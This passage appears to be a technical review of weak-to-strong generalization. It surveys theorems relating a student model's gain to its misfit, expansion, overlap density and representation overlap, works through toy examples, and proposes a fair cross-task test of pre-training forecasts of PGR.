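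Student performance also depends on when training stops. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes before one full pass through the data. On language tasks, using true labels to choose the best stopping point raised PGR by 15 percentage points.

### Does the strong model already represent the task?

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels can work because the strong model has already learned the task, or something close to it, during pretraining. The labels then only have to indicate which of the model's abilities to use. They call a task salient if the model represents it clearly, and they propose the accuracy of a linear head as one possible measure of salience. The table gives average accuracies on some of the language tasks.

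| Training of the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear head on frozen features, true labels | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear head with true labels | 78% |
| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

The frozen features did not fully represent the tasks, at least not in a form a linear head could use. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap to full fine-tuning on true labels, so even imperfect labels made the features better suited to predicting the correct answers. Scores such as the H-score and LogME are computed before training, so they would not measure this improvement.

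An experiment on reward modelling offers more direct support for the salience hypothesis. Before weak-to-strong training, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. PGR rose by about 10–20%, even when they gave the strong ceiling model the same extra training. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student examples of good answers.

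Neither result shows that more salient tasks have larger gains, because that would require comparing salience with PGR task by task, and the accuracies in the table are averages. Salience also doesn't account for the supervisor's mistakes. The student will probably learn these too if they are as easy to learn as the correct answers. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this in initial experiments with artificial errors, where students gained more when the errors were harder to imitate. Larger students also agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones.

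### Gain and disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about regression. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $f_w$ the weak model and $f_{sw}$ the student trained on the weak model's labels. The distance $d(f,g)$ is the mean squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $g$. Under the theorem's assumptions,

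$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w)$$

The last term is the misfit, or how much the student still disagrees with its teacher after training. The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by at least this amount.

The proof treats functions as points in space. The student can choose any function in a set $V$, and training picks the one closest to $f_w$. Expanding the square gives

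$$d(f_w,f^*) = d(f_w,f_{sw}) + d(f_{sw},f^*) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*-f_{sw})(f_{sw}-f_w)\big]$$

The last term cannot be negative if $V$ contains $f^*$ and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. If the term were negative, moving the student slightly towards $f^*$ would keep it in $V$ and bring it closer to $f_w$, but the student is already the closest function in $V$ to $f_w$. The inequality follows. Linear heads on frozen features form a convex set. Without a limit on their weights, the last term is exactly zero and the gain equals the misfit.

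In this example, toy model A is the student's feature extractor. The true target is the first coordinate, and the weak model gets the first two examples wrong.

| Example | Features | True target | Weak label | Student's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The weak model's mean squared error is 0.5, while the student's error and the misfit are both 0.25. Half of the weak model's squared error comes from a term in the second coordinate, which a linear head can represent and so copies, and the rest comes from a term in the product of the two coordinates, which no linear head can represent. A head trained on true labels would have no error, so PGR measured by squared error is 0.5.

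An unrestricted linear head would make the same predictions with model B. The result changes if both models' features have the same total variance and the head has a ridge penalty of 1, as in the earlier discussion of kernels. The head on B then fits only 44% of the true pattern but 88% of the irrelevant coordinate. The student's error is 0.50, which is no gain, although the misfit rises to 0.56. With the same penalty, the head on A has an error of 0.20. Disagreement indicates improvement only if the student can learn the true function, which the head on B largely cannot do under this penalty.

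Charikar and colleagues observed a similar failure when they swapped the teacher and student in a simulation. The student now had worse features than its teacher, and its accuracy fell by about the amount of the misfit. The same happened to an eight-layer student with a two-layer teacher when both had very little pretraining data, because the larger network had learned worse features. Predicting the change in accuracy therefore requires knowing which model has the better features for the task, as well as the misfit.

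### Molecules, essays and reviews

Charikar and colleagues used linear heads in all their tests on real data. For three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility, the strong model was a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs, and the weak models had two layers and were pretrained for two epochs. They report that the gain closely matched the misfit. They also report largely the same trend for scoring essays by learners of English, where the student was a version of BERT, and for rating French reviews of public services.

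The molecular results fit the theory less closely. For eight weak models on each of three datasets, Charikar and colleagues tabulate the weak error minus the misfit, which should be at least as large as the student's error. The average student error was larger in all 24 cases, by at most 0.17 on the Lipop dataset but by at least 1.1 on ESOL, where student errors were between 1.4 and 3.4. The theorem for finite samples and imperfect features allows for additional error, which they acknowledge was not negligible here. Although the gain was smaller than the misfit in every case, it could still rise with the misfit.

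They also suggest using the same quantity to choose among weak teachers, by picking the student with the lowest weak error minus misfit. This found the best student on two of the three datasets. The published averages also allow a test of a simpler rule that ranks the weak models by layer width, widest first. The table gives Kendall's tau between each rule's ranking of the students and their actual order.

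| Dataset | Weak error minus misfit | Width of weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| ESOL | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| FreeSolv | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Choosing by width also gives the best student on two datasets, and on the third it gives a student with a lower error than the misfit rule does (4.8 compared with 5.0). Unlike misfit, which is known only after training, width is known beforehand. The misfit rule also requires the weak model's error on true labels, and anyone with those labels could test the trained students directly.

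Training a linear head with squared loss is a regression, so the misfit takes little compute to calculate from frozen features and weak labels. The misfit must be measured on new examples, because a head with more features than training examples can usually fit the weak labels exactly. Full fine-tuning is harder to predict. Burns and colleagues expected a student with unlimited data to copy its supervisor perfectly, which would reduce both the misfit and the gain to zero. Any gain would then depend on limited data and early stopping, which the theorem does not cover.

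The theorem also does not cover classification, and all the language tasks in the original experiment were classification tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the theorem to a loss that compares output distributions. Under certain assumptions, the gain is again at least as large as the disagreement.

### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

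Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied classification using the similarity between examples. Suppose the weak teacher labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. It will label "an incredible waste of time" positive and "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that treats the two phrases as paraphrases must give them the same label, so it cannot copy both of the teacher's labels. If most paraphrases have correct labels, the student will tend to correct the mistake.

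The features determine whether this happens. A student given only word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher exactly. Lang and colleagues used a linear head on sentence embeddings, which come from a model trained to give similar sentences similar vectors.

Their theory measures how well the correctly and incorrectly labelled examples are connected. The expansion $c$ is the largest number for which the following holds: any sufficiently large group containing a share $p$ of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among at least a share $cp$ of the incorrectly labelled ones. The theorem considers only groups that a possible student could produce. If the teacher's error rate on a class is $\alpha$ and the student always gives neighbours the same label, then under further conditions

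$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with teacher} + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac32 c\right)$$

They tested this on IMDb film reviews that contained one of the two words. The table gives the bound and the highest student error in five training runs. For negative reviews, the bound comes from a tighter version of the formula.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Expansion | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
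| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly separated the class on which the student improved from the one on which it did not. This is promising, but it comes from two classes of one dataset.

Expansion cannot be used as a forecast in practice. Measuring it requires true labels to identify the teacher's mistakes and a way to generate neighbours. Lang and colleagues generated them with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Finding the least connected group exactly is intractable, so they trained many students on different samples and took the lowest value. The bound also includes the student's disagreement with its teacher, which also depends on training. They present the procedure as a check on their assumptions, not a method for choosing tasks.

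### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, built on this theory to define overlap density, which does not require a trained student. They assume that an example can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both. The weak model labels an example correctly if the easy pattern is present, so the student can learn what the hard pattern means from examples that contain both. The student can then classify examples that contain only the hard pattern, on which the weak model can do no better than chance.

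The patterns are unlabeled, so Shin and colleagues estimate the overlap in two steps. They first set aside the examples on which the weak model has low confidence, because these probably contain only the hard pattern. Then, for each remaining example, they compute the largest absolute inner product between its feature vector and those of the set-aside examples. A high value suggests that the example also contains the hard pattern.

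If the first feature represents the easy pattern and the second the hard one, an example with both patterns might be (1, 1), one with only the easy pattern (1, 0), and one with only the hard pattern (0, 1). The inner product of the hard-only example with the example that has both patterns is 1, and with the easy-only example it is 0. Real features do not separate the patterns so neatly, and the theory predicts more mistakes as noise and the number of dimensions increase.

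Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, using a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 8 billion, and training only linear heads. They varied the share of detected overlap examples in the student's training data from 0% to 100%. The student generally improved as the share rose. On some datasets it came close to the strong model's ceiling, but on others it stayed near or fell below the weak model's accuracy. They attribute the failures to too few overlap examples or too many detection errors.

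This experiment does not isolate the effect of the hard pattern. The weak model is also confident on the detected examples, so increasing their share probably makes the labels more accurate. A better control would replace them with examples that contain only the easy pattern but on which the weak model is equally confident.

Overlap density can be estimated before weak-to-strong training from the weak model's confidence and feature vectors for the new examples, without their true labels. Testing it as a forecast would require comparing the natural overlap density of different datasets with their PGR. The main experiment instead changes the density within each dataset, which gives evidence about the mechanism but little evidence about whether the estimate would rank tasks correctly.

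### When the two models use different features

In the accounts based on neighbours and patterns, the student corrects cases that the teacher cannot handle. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, ask why a student can also improve on a teacher whose features are good enough for the task. In their account, a teacher trained on few true labels fits some of the noise in those labels and passes it on to the student.

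They analyse linear regression on frozen features, which they extend to full fine-tuning by using gradients as features. The intrinsic dimension of a model is the number of independent directions in which its features vary, $d_s$ for the strong model and $d_w$ for the weak one. The correlation dimension $d_{s\wedge w}$ measures how much the two sets of directions overlap. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular and equals the smaller of the two dimensions if one set contains the other. If the teacher trains on $n$ noisy labels and the student on $N$ weak labels, the parts of their errors that come from noise are proportional to

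$$\text{teacher: } \frac{d_w}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w-d_{s\wedge w}}{n}$$

The student inherits the teacher's noise in the directions they share. In the other directions, the noise is effectively random for the student and mostly averages out over many examples. Dong and colleagues compare this to recognising a car's make. If the teacher uses the car's shape and the student uses the logo, the teacher's mistakes about shapes have little relation to the logos.

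Suppose $d_w = 20$, $d_s = 10$, $n = 200$ and $N = 1{,}000$. The teacher's value is 0.1. The student's is 0.0505 if the teacher's directions include all of the student's, 0.0258 if the correlation dimension is 5, and 0.001 if there is no overlap. Less similar features therefore lead to a larger gain, provided both models can represent the task well. Dong and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025) in which weak-to-strong performance was better for less similar models.

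In principle, one can estimate both dimensions from frozen features of unlabelled examples before training the student. Xue and colleagues proposed a kernel-based predictor with the same advantage at about the same time. Real features rarely have an exact number of dimensions because their variance falls off gradually, so an estimate needs a cut-off or a ridge penalty. Separately pretrained models also do not share a coordinate system, so their overlap has to be estimated from their outputs on the same examples.

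But the dimensions do not depend on the labels. If two tasks use the same texts, one labeled for sentiment and the other for grammar, the formula gives the same ratio of student noise to teacher noise for both. Any difference between their gains must come from how well each model's features represent the two tasks, and measuring that requires some true labels.

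## Forecasting weak-to-strong gains from frozen representations (2025–2026)

In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) start from the frozen features of both models, as Dong and colleagues do, but derive a formula that includes the true labels. The formula estimates how far a student trained on weak labels will fall below its strong ceiling. They then remove the true labels to get a simpler measure, which they test on 200 weak models.

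### Which mistakes the student copies

The theory covers linear heads trained on frozen features with squared error and a ridge penalty. It divides each model's features into two parts. The main directions have enough variance that one can estimate their true structure from a sample. In the remaining directions, the features of different examples are either very small or nearly perpendicular to one another. A head can use these directions to memorise its training labels, but this has almost no effect on its predictions for new examples.

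Let $K_w$ and $K_s$ be the kernel matrices of the weak and strong models' main directions, computed on the student's $n$ training examples. Define

$$P_w = K_w\,(K_w+\lambda_w I)^{-1}, \qquad P_s = K_s\,(K_s+\lambda_s I)^{-1}$$

Multiplying the labels by $P_w$ gives the predictions of a ridge regression on the weak model's main directions. This keeps the fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda_w)$ of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu$. The constants $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_s$ each include the explicit penalty plus an amount for the remaining directions. The remaining directions add roughly the same number to every diagonal entry of the full kernel matrix, which has the same effect as increasing the penalty.

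The weak model learns from true labels on a separate set of examples. With enough data, its predictions on the student's examples are close to $P_w y$, so its mistakes are $y - P_w y = (I-P_w)\,y$. On the main directions, a student trained on these predictions will predict $P_sP_w y$. If it had the true labels, it would predict $P_s y$. The difference is

$$P_s y - P_s P_w y = P_s(I-P_w)\,y$$

The student therefore copies the part of the teacher's mistakes that the strong model's main directions can fit. Xue and colleagues prove that this also holds on new data. The mean squared difference between the predictions of the student and those of the strong ceiling is

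$$\text{gap} \approx \frac1n\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\|^2$$

with an error that vanishes as the sample grows. If the penalties are small and the features well behaved, the student's own error is approximately this gap plus the error of the strong ceiling.

Toy model A can serve as the strong model, paired with a weak model that has only A's first coordinate. If the label is the first coordinate and the penalties are negligible, the weak model makes no mistakes and the gap is 0. If the label is the second coordinate, the weak model can only predict 0 for every example. The student copies these predictions, so the gap is 1, even though the strong features determine the label exactly.

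The result holds even if the student fits every weak label in its training set, including the wrong ones. In the theories of Lang and colleagues and of Shin and colleagues, the gain comes from the student not fitting some of the wrong labels. Here the student can memorise the wrong labels in directions that do not matter for new examples, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Its disagreement with the teacher is then zero on the training examples, even though it does better than the teacher on new ones.

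The theorem assumes that both models have enough data to average out label noise along the main directions. It therefore leaves out the mechanism that Dong and colleagues study, in which the teacher learns noise from a small set of true labels. A forecast for a task with few true labels might need both theories.

### The measure without labels

The labels can be removed by considering the worst case. For any labels with mean square $C$,

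$$\text{gap} \le C\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2$$

up to the same vanishing error. The operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. It is large if the strong model can easily fit some pattern that the weak model cannot fit.

That pattern may have nothing to do with the task. In the example with toy model A, the norm is 1 for both tasks, although the gap is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The norm can differ between tasks with different inputs, but it still describes the worst possible labels for those inputs.

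The norm is better suited to comparing weak models on a single task, where $C$ and the strong ceiling stay the same, and Xue and colleagues use it this way. They derive a second bound from the norm of $P_s(I-P_w)P_s$. The bound is tighter when the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, but the two norms predicted student errors about equally well.

### Tests on 200 weak models

Each of the three experiments has one strong model and many weak ones.

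| Strong model | Weak models | Datasets | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small networks pretrained on molecules | Three molecular properties | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Full fine-tuning |

For each dataset, Xue and colleagues trained one student per weak model and compared the students' errors with the norms. They report a strong positive Spearman correlation on all eight datasets, so a smaller norm tended to mean a more accurate student. The last experiment is the most surprising because it used full fine-tuning, which changes the features that the theory assumes are fixed.

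The norm also predicted student performance better than measures of model size did. The 150 molecular models came in three widths, each pretrained for between 1 and 50 epochs, and some narrow models with long pretraining produced better students than wider models with less. Ranking teachers by width had worked fairly well in Charikar and colleagues' experiments, but all their weak models had the same amount of pretraining. Among the smaller language models in the third experiment, the size of the internal outputs predicted student error poorly, while the norm still correlated strongly with it.

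Some of the reported correlation in that experiment comes from tuning. Computing the norm requires a cut-off and a penalty for each of the two models. The cut-off decides which directions count as main ones. In the molecular experiment, all four constants were 0.1 on every dataset. With the embedding models, both datasets shared one set of values, but the weak and strong penalties differed by a factor of 100, and the paper does not explain why. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues tried two cut-offs and seven values for each penalty, or 98 combinations, and reported the best result on each dataset.

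Finding the best combination requires the errors of the trained students, which the norm is supposed to predict, so someone with a new dataset would have to choose a combination without them. However, the results were not very sensitive to this choice, and even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6 on all three datasets. For 28 models in random order, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.19, so 0.6 is unlikely to be luck. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because some of the models come from the same families.

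For Qwen-7B and its teachers, Xue and colleagues used the internal outputs of all the layers as features, after finding that the last layer alone gave worse results.

The most important missing comparison is with the weak models' own accuracy, a much stronger baseline than their size. A more accurate teacher usually produces a more accurate student, and the weak models varied widely in quality. The 22 embedding models included one that averages word vectors. Anyone who has trained a teacher on true labels can hold some of them back to measure its accuracy, so the norm is useful only if it improves on predictions based on that accuracy.

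The main limitation is that each correlation in the three experiments compares teachers on a fixed task with a fixed student, so the results provide no direct evidence about which tasks would show large weak-to-strong gains.

### Three tasks and three different orders

Xue and colleagues illustrate their theory with an example that also shows why ranking tasks is harder. The true label $y$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has a feature equal to $y$, while the weak model's best feature is

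$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\;y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\;\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is independent noise with variance 1. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the feature's variance that comes from the label. Both models also have many dimensions of pure noise, which let a head memorise its training labels.

With enough data, the best weak head multiplies $q$ by $\sqrt\eta$ and predicts $\eta y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$. The difference between the label and this prediction is

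$$(1-\eta)\,y - \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\;\zeta$$

Its mean square is $(1-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta) = 1-\eta$. The strong model's main direction can fit the first part of the mistake but not the second. The student therefore predicts $\eta y$, and its error is $(1-\eta)^2$. The strong ceiling has no error. The gain is then

$$(1-\eta) - (1-\eta)^2 = \eta(1-\eta)$$

and dividing it by the original gap of $1-\eta$ gives a PGR (the share of the gap recovered) of $\eta$.

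Suppose three tasks differ only in $\eta$. In the last two columns, each task is to classify whether $y$ is positive.

| $\eta$ | Weak error | Student error | Gain | PGR | Weak accuracy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 68% | 32 points |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 78% | 22 points |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 90% | 10 points |

The middle task has the largest reduction in squared error, and the task with $\eta=0.9$ has the smallest. But the task with $\eta=0.9$ has the highest PGR, and the task with $\eta=0.3$ has the largest gain in accuracy. PGR measured by accuracy is the same for all three tasks, because $\eta y$ always has the same sign as $y$ and so the student is 100% accurate on each. Anyone forecasting "which tasks gain most" therefore has to state which measure they are using.

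The strong features have the same relation to the true labels in all three tasks, so the H-score, LogME or any other score computed from those features and true labels would be identical, regardless of the weak model's ability. Such a score may predict the strong ceiling, but in this example it cannot predict the gain, the PGR or the student's error.

### Which labels each predictor needs

Two other kinds of predictor use information about the weak model. One scores the strong model's features on the weak model's labels instead of the true labels. The other, the labelled formula for the gap, uses both models' features and the true labels.

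In the example, the share of the weak labels' variance that a strong linear head explains, $R^2$, matches PGR exactly. The weak predictions have variance $\eta$, and the part that the strong model can fit has variance $\eta^2$, so $R^2$ and PGR both equal $\eta$. But $R^2$ can be misleading when the strong model has better features. If $\zeta$ were also one of its features, the student could reproduce the weak labels exactly, so $R^2$ would rise to 1 while PGR fell to 0.

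The misfit, or mean squared disagreement between student and teacher on new examples, equals the gain in both cases. It is $\eta(1-\eta)$ in the original example and 0 in the modified one. This agrees with Charikar and colleagues' result for a strong model that can represent the task exactly.

The gap formula gives $(1-\eta)^2$ in the original example and $1-\eta$ in the modified one. To turn it into a forecast of PGR, the weak error can be estimated from $(I-P_w)\,y$ and the ceiling's error from $(I-P_s)\,y$. Then

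$$\text{predicted PGR} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{weak error} - \text{ceiling error}}$$

| Predictor | Labels needed | Original example | Strong model also has $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong features, true labels ($R^2$) | True | 1 | 1 |
| Strong features, weak labels ($R^2$) | Weak | $\eta$ | 1 |
| Strong features, weak labels (misfit) | Weak | $\eta(1-\eta)$ | 0 |
| Both models' features (predicted PGR) | True | $\eta$ | 0 |
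| Actual gain | | $\eta(1-\eta)$ | 0 |
| Actual PGR | | $\eta$ | 0 |

The teacher that produces the weak labels is normally trained on true labels. But the predictors that use only weak labels need no further true labels on the student's examples, which matters for tasks where people cannot supply reliable labels.

The formula for both models uses the most information, but it can fail on small samples. When there are more main directions than examples and the penalties are small, $P_w$ and $P_s$ can fit any labels, so all the estimated errors shrink towards zero. The original H-score failed in the same way.

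For linear heads, one can measure PGR directly instead of predicting it, because training the weak head, the student and the ceiling takes very little computation once both models' features are available. The formula would be most useful for full fine-tuning, where the linear theory is least reliable. The PGR measured with linear heads could also serve as a forecast for full fine-tuning, and any more elaborate score should predict better than this baseline.

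*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also supports using both models' features. It studies data with misleading cues, such as the backgrounds behind cows and camels, where the similarity between the weak and strong representations is again a key factor controlling the gain.

### When weak labels cannot settle the question

The misfit equals the gain only if the strong features can represent the true target. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what happens otherwise. Let $q$ now stand for the teacher's prediction minus the student's. For a linear head without a penalty, in the limit of unlimited data,

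$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[q^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,q]$$

The first term is the misfit. The second is zero if the strong features can represent the target, because the student has then learned everything in the teacher's predictions that correlates with the target. If the strong features miss part of the target, the teacher's predictions may contain correct information that the student cannot learn, and the disagreement between teacher and student then includes that information.

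Li and Cai construct two possible targets for the same inputs, teacher and student. The misfit is 1 in both cases, but the second term makes the gain −1 for one target and 3 for the other. The two cases cannot be distinguished using unlabelled data, however much is available. The numbers are not typical, because the teacher is so poor that always predicting zero would be better, but the second term arises in general. It is probably not negligible for language models, since linear heads on frozen features performed well below full fine-tuning in Burns and colleagues' experiments.

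A few true labels are enough to estimate the missing term, because it is a single average. In Xue and colleagues' example with $\eta = 0.6$, 100 labelled examples would estimate the gain of 0.24 with a standard error of about 0.10, and 400 would halve that error. The number of labels needed does not grow with the number of strong features. Li and Cai prove a more general version of this result for choosing among several teachers, where the number of labels needed depends on how much the unlabelled data leave unresolved.

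They also show that the teachers' accuracy is not enough to predict the student's error. In two cases, the teachers have a mean squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error is lower when the teachers' largest errors lie in directions that the student cannot represent. The same distinction applies in the modified example, where adding $\zeta$ to the strong features removed the gain without changing the weak accuracy.

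### A fair test across tasks

A test of these forecasts should keep the weak and strong models fixed and vary the task. For each task, researchers would train the weak model, the student and the strong ceiling, preferably with several random seeds, and compare the results with scores computed before training.

Tests of these scores should use the weak model's accuracy and the number of classes as the main baselines. In Xue and colleagues' original example, the weak model's error alone determines the student's error, the gain and PGR, so a formula based on both models' features adds nothing. Such a formula can help only if tasks differ in how much of the weak model's error the student can learn. The number of classes matters because it drove many of the earlier results on target task selection. Using only binary tasks, as Burns and colleagues did for language, keeps it constant, though class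 balance can still vary.

Weak accuracy needs careful handling as a baseline because PGR is calculated from it. If the test set happens to be easy for the weak model, measured weak accuracy rises and measured PGR falls, as long as the student is below the ceiling. Using the same test examples for both would therefore create a correlation out of sampling noise. Two separate test sets avoid this. Tasks where the weak model is close to the ceiling should be left out of the PGR comparison because PGR is too noisy there.

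The number of weak labels should be the same for every task. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that an intermediate number of weak labels is best in a linear model, and cites experiments on language models in which adding more weak labels eventually removed the gain. If datasets kept their original sizes, a score that mainly followed dataset size could look like a good forecast.

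Comparisons between tasks should also control for the teacher's regularisation. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for ridge regression that a student can compensate for a teacher whose regularisation penalty is too small. A badly tuned teacher could therefore make a task look unusually well suited to weak-to-strong training. The simplest rule is to tune the teacher the same way on every task, without using the student's results.

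Researchers should choose each score's settings, such as the layer, the cut-off and the penalties, on one group of tasks and then fix them for the rest. Datasets made from the same source should be in the same group, or the held-out tasks will be too similar to the ones used for tuning.

The test also needs more tasks than most studies have. With the 22 language datasets of Burns and colleagues, Kendall's tau for a random order has a standard deviation of 0.15, so a tau of 0.3 would be only two standard deviations from chance. With 70 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 0.08. A significant correlation would not be enough, since weak accuracy might produce the same one. The clearest evidence would be that adding the score to weak accuracy and class count reduces forecasting error on held-out tasks, and that the same improvement appears with a second pair of models.

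A test that combined language tasks, chess and reward modelling would need another baseline that predicts the average PGR for each kind of task. Burns and colleagues found such large differences in PGR between these groups that a score could do well just by identifying the kind of task.

### The nearest evidence from 2026

None of the 2026 papers discussed here reports such a test, and possibly nobody has run one. The closest is *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), which compares many tasks but uses ordinary fine-tuning. It covers 11 language models and 70 relations (types of fact, such as which city is a country's capital). It measures how well a linear method can read each relation from the model's representations before fine-tuning. It then fine-tunes the model on a new relation built on the old one and measures how well the new knowledge generalises.

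For one model, MiniCPM5-2B-Base, the correlation between linear readability and generalisation was 0.92 or 0.93 in each of three runs. Each run used a new random seed and built the new relations from new random one-to-one mappings. Readability predicted generalisation better than the model's ability to recall the facts did, and it remained predictive after controlling for recall, the size of the relation and how often its subjects occur.

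This is encouraging for scores based on frozen features, because it concerns differences between tasks and includes the kind of controls that many earlier studies lacked. But readability is a property of the strong model alone. In the three-task example it would be the same for every task, so it could forecast weak-to-strong gains only if real tasks differ in ways the example leaves out. For instance, the tasks that the strong model represents clearly might also be those on which weak models make mistakes that are hard to learn.

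Burns and colleagues showed with linear heads that weak-to-strong training can also change the strong model's features. Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse this case theoretically in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their strong model starts with representations organised into separate groups of directions, and it learns the direction a task needs while training on weak labels. A score computed before training could measure whether the right group exists, but a linear head on the frozen features might still do poorly if the task's direction only becomes prominent during training.
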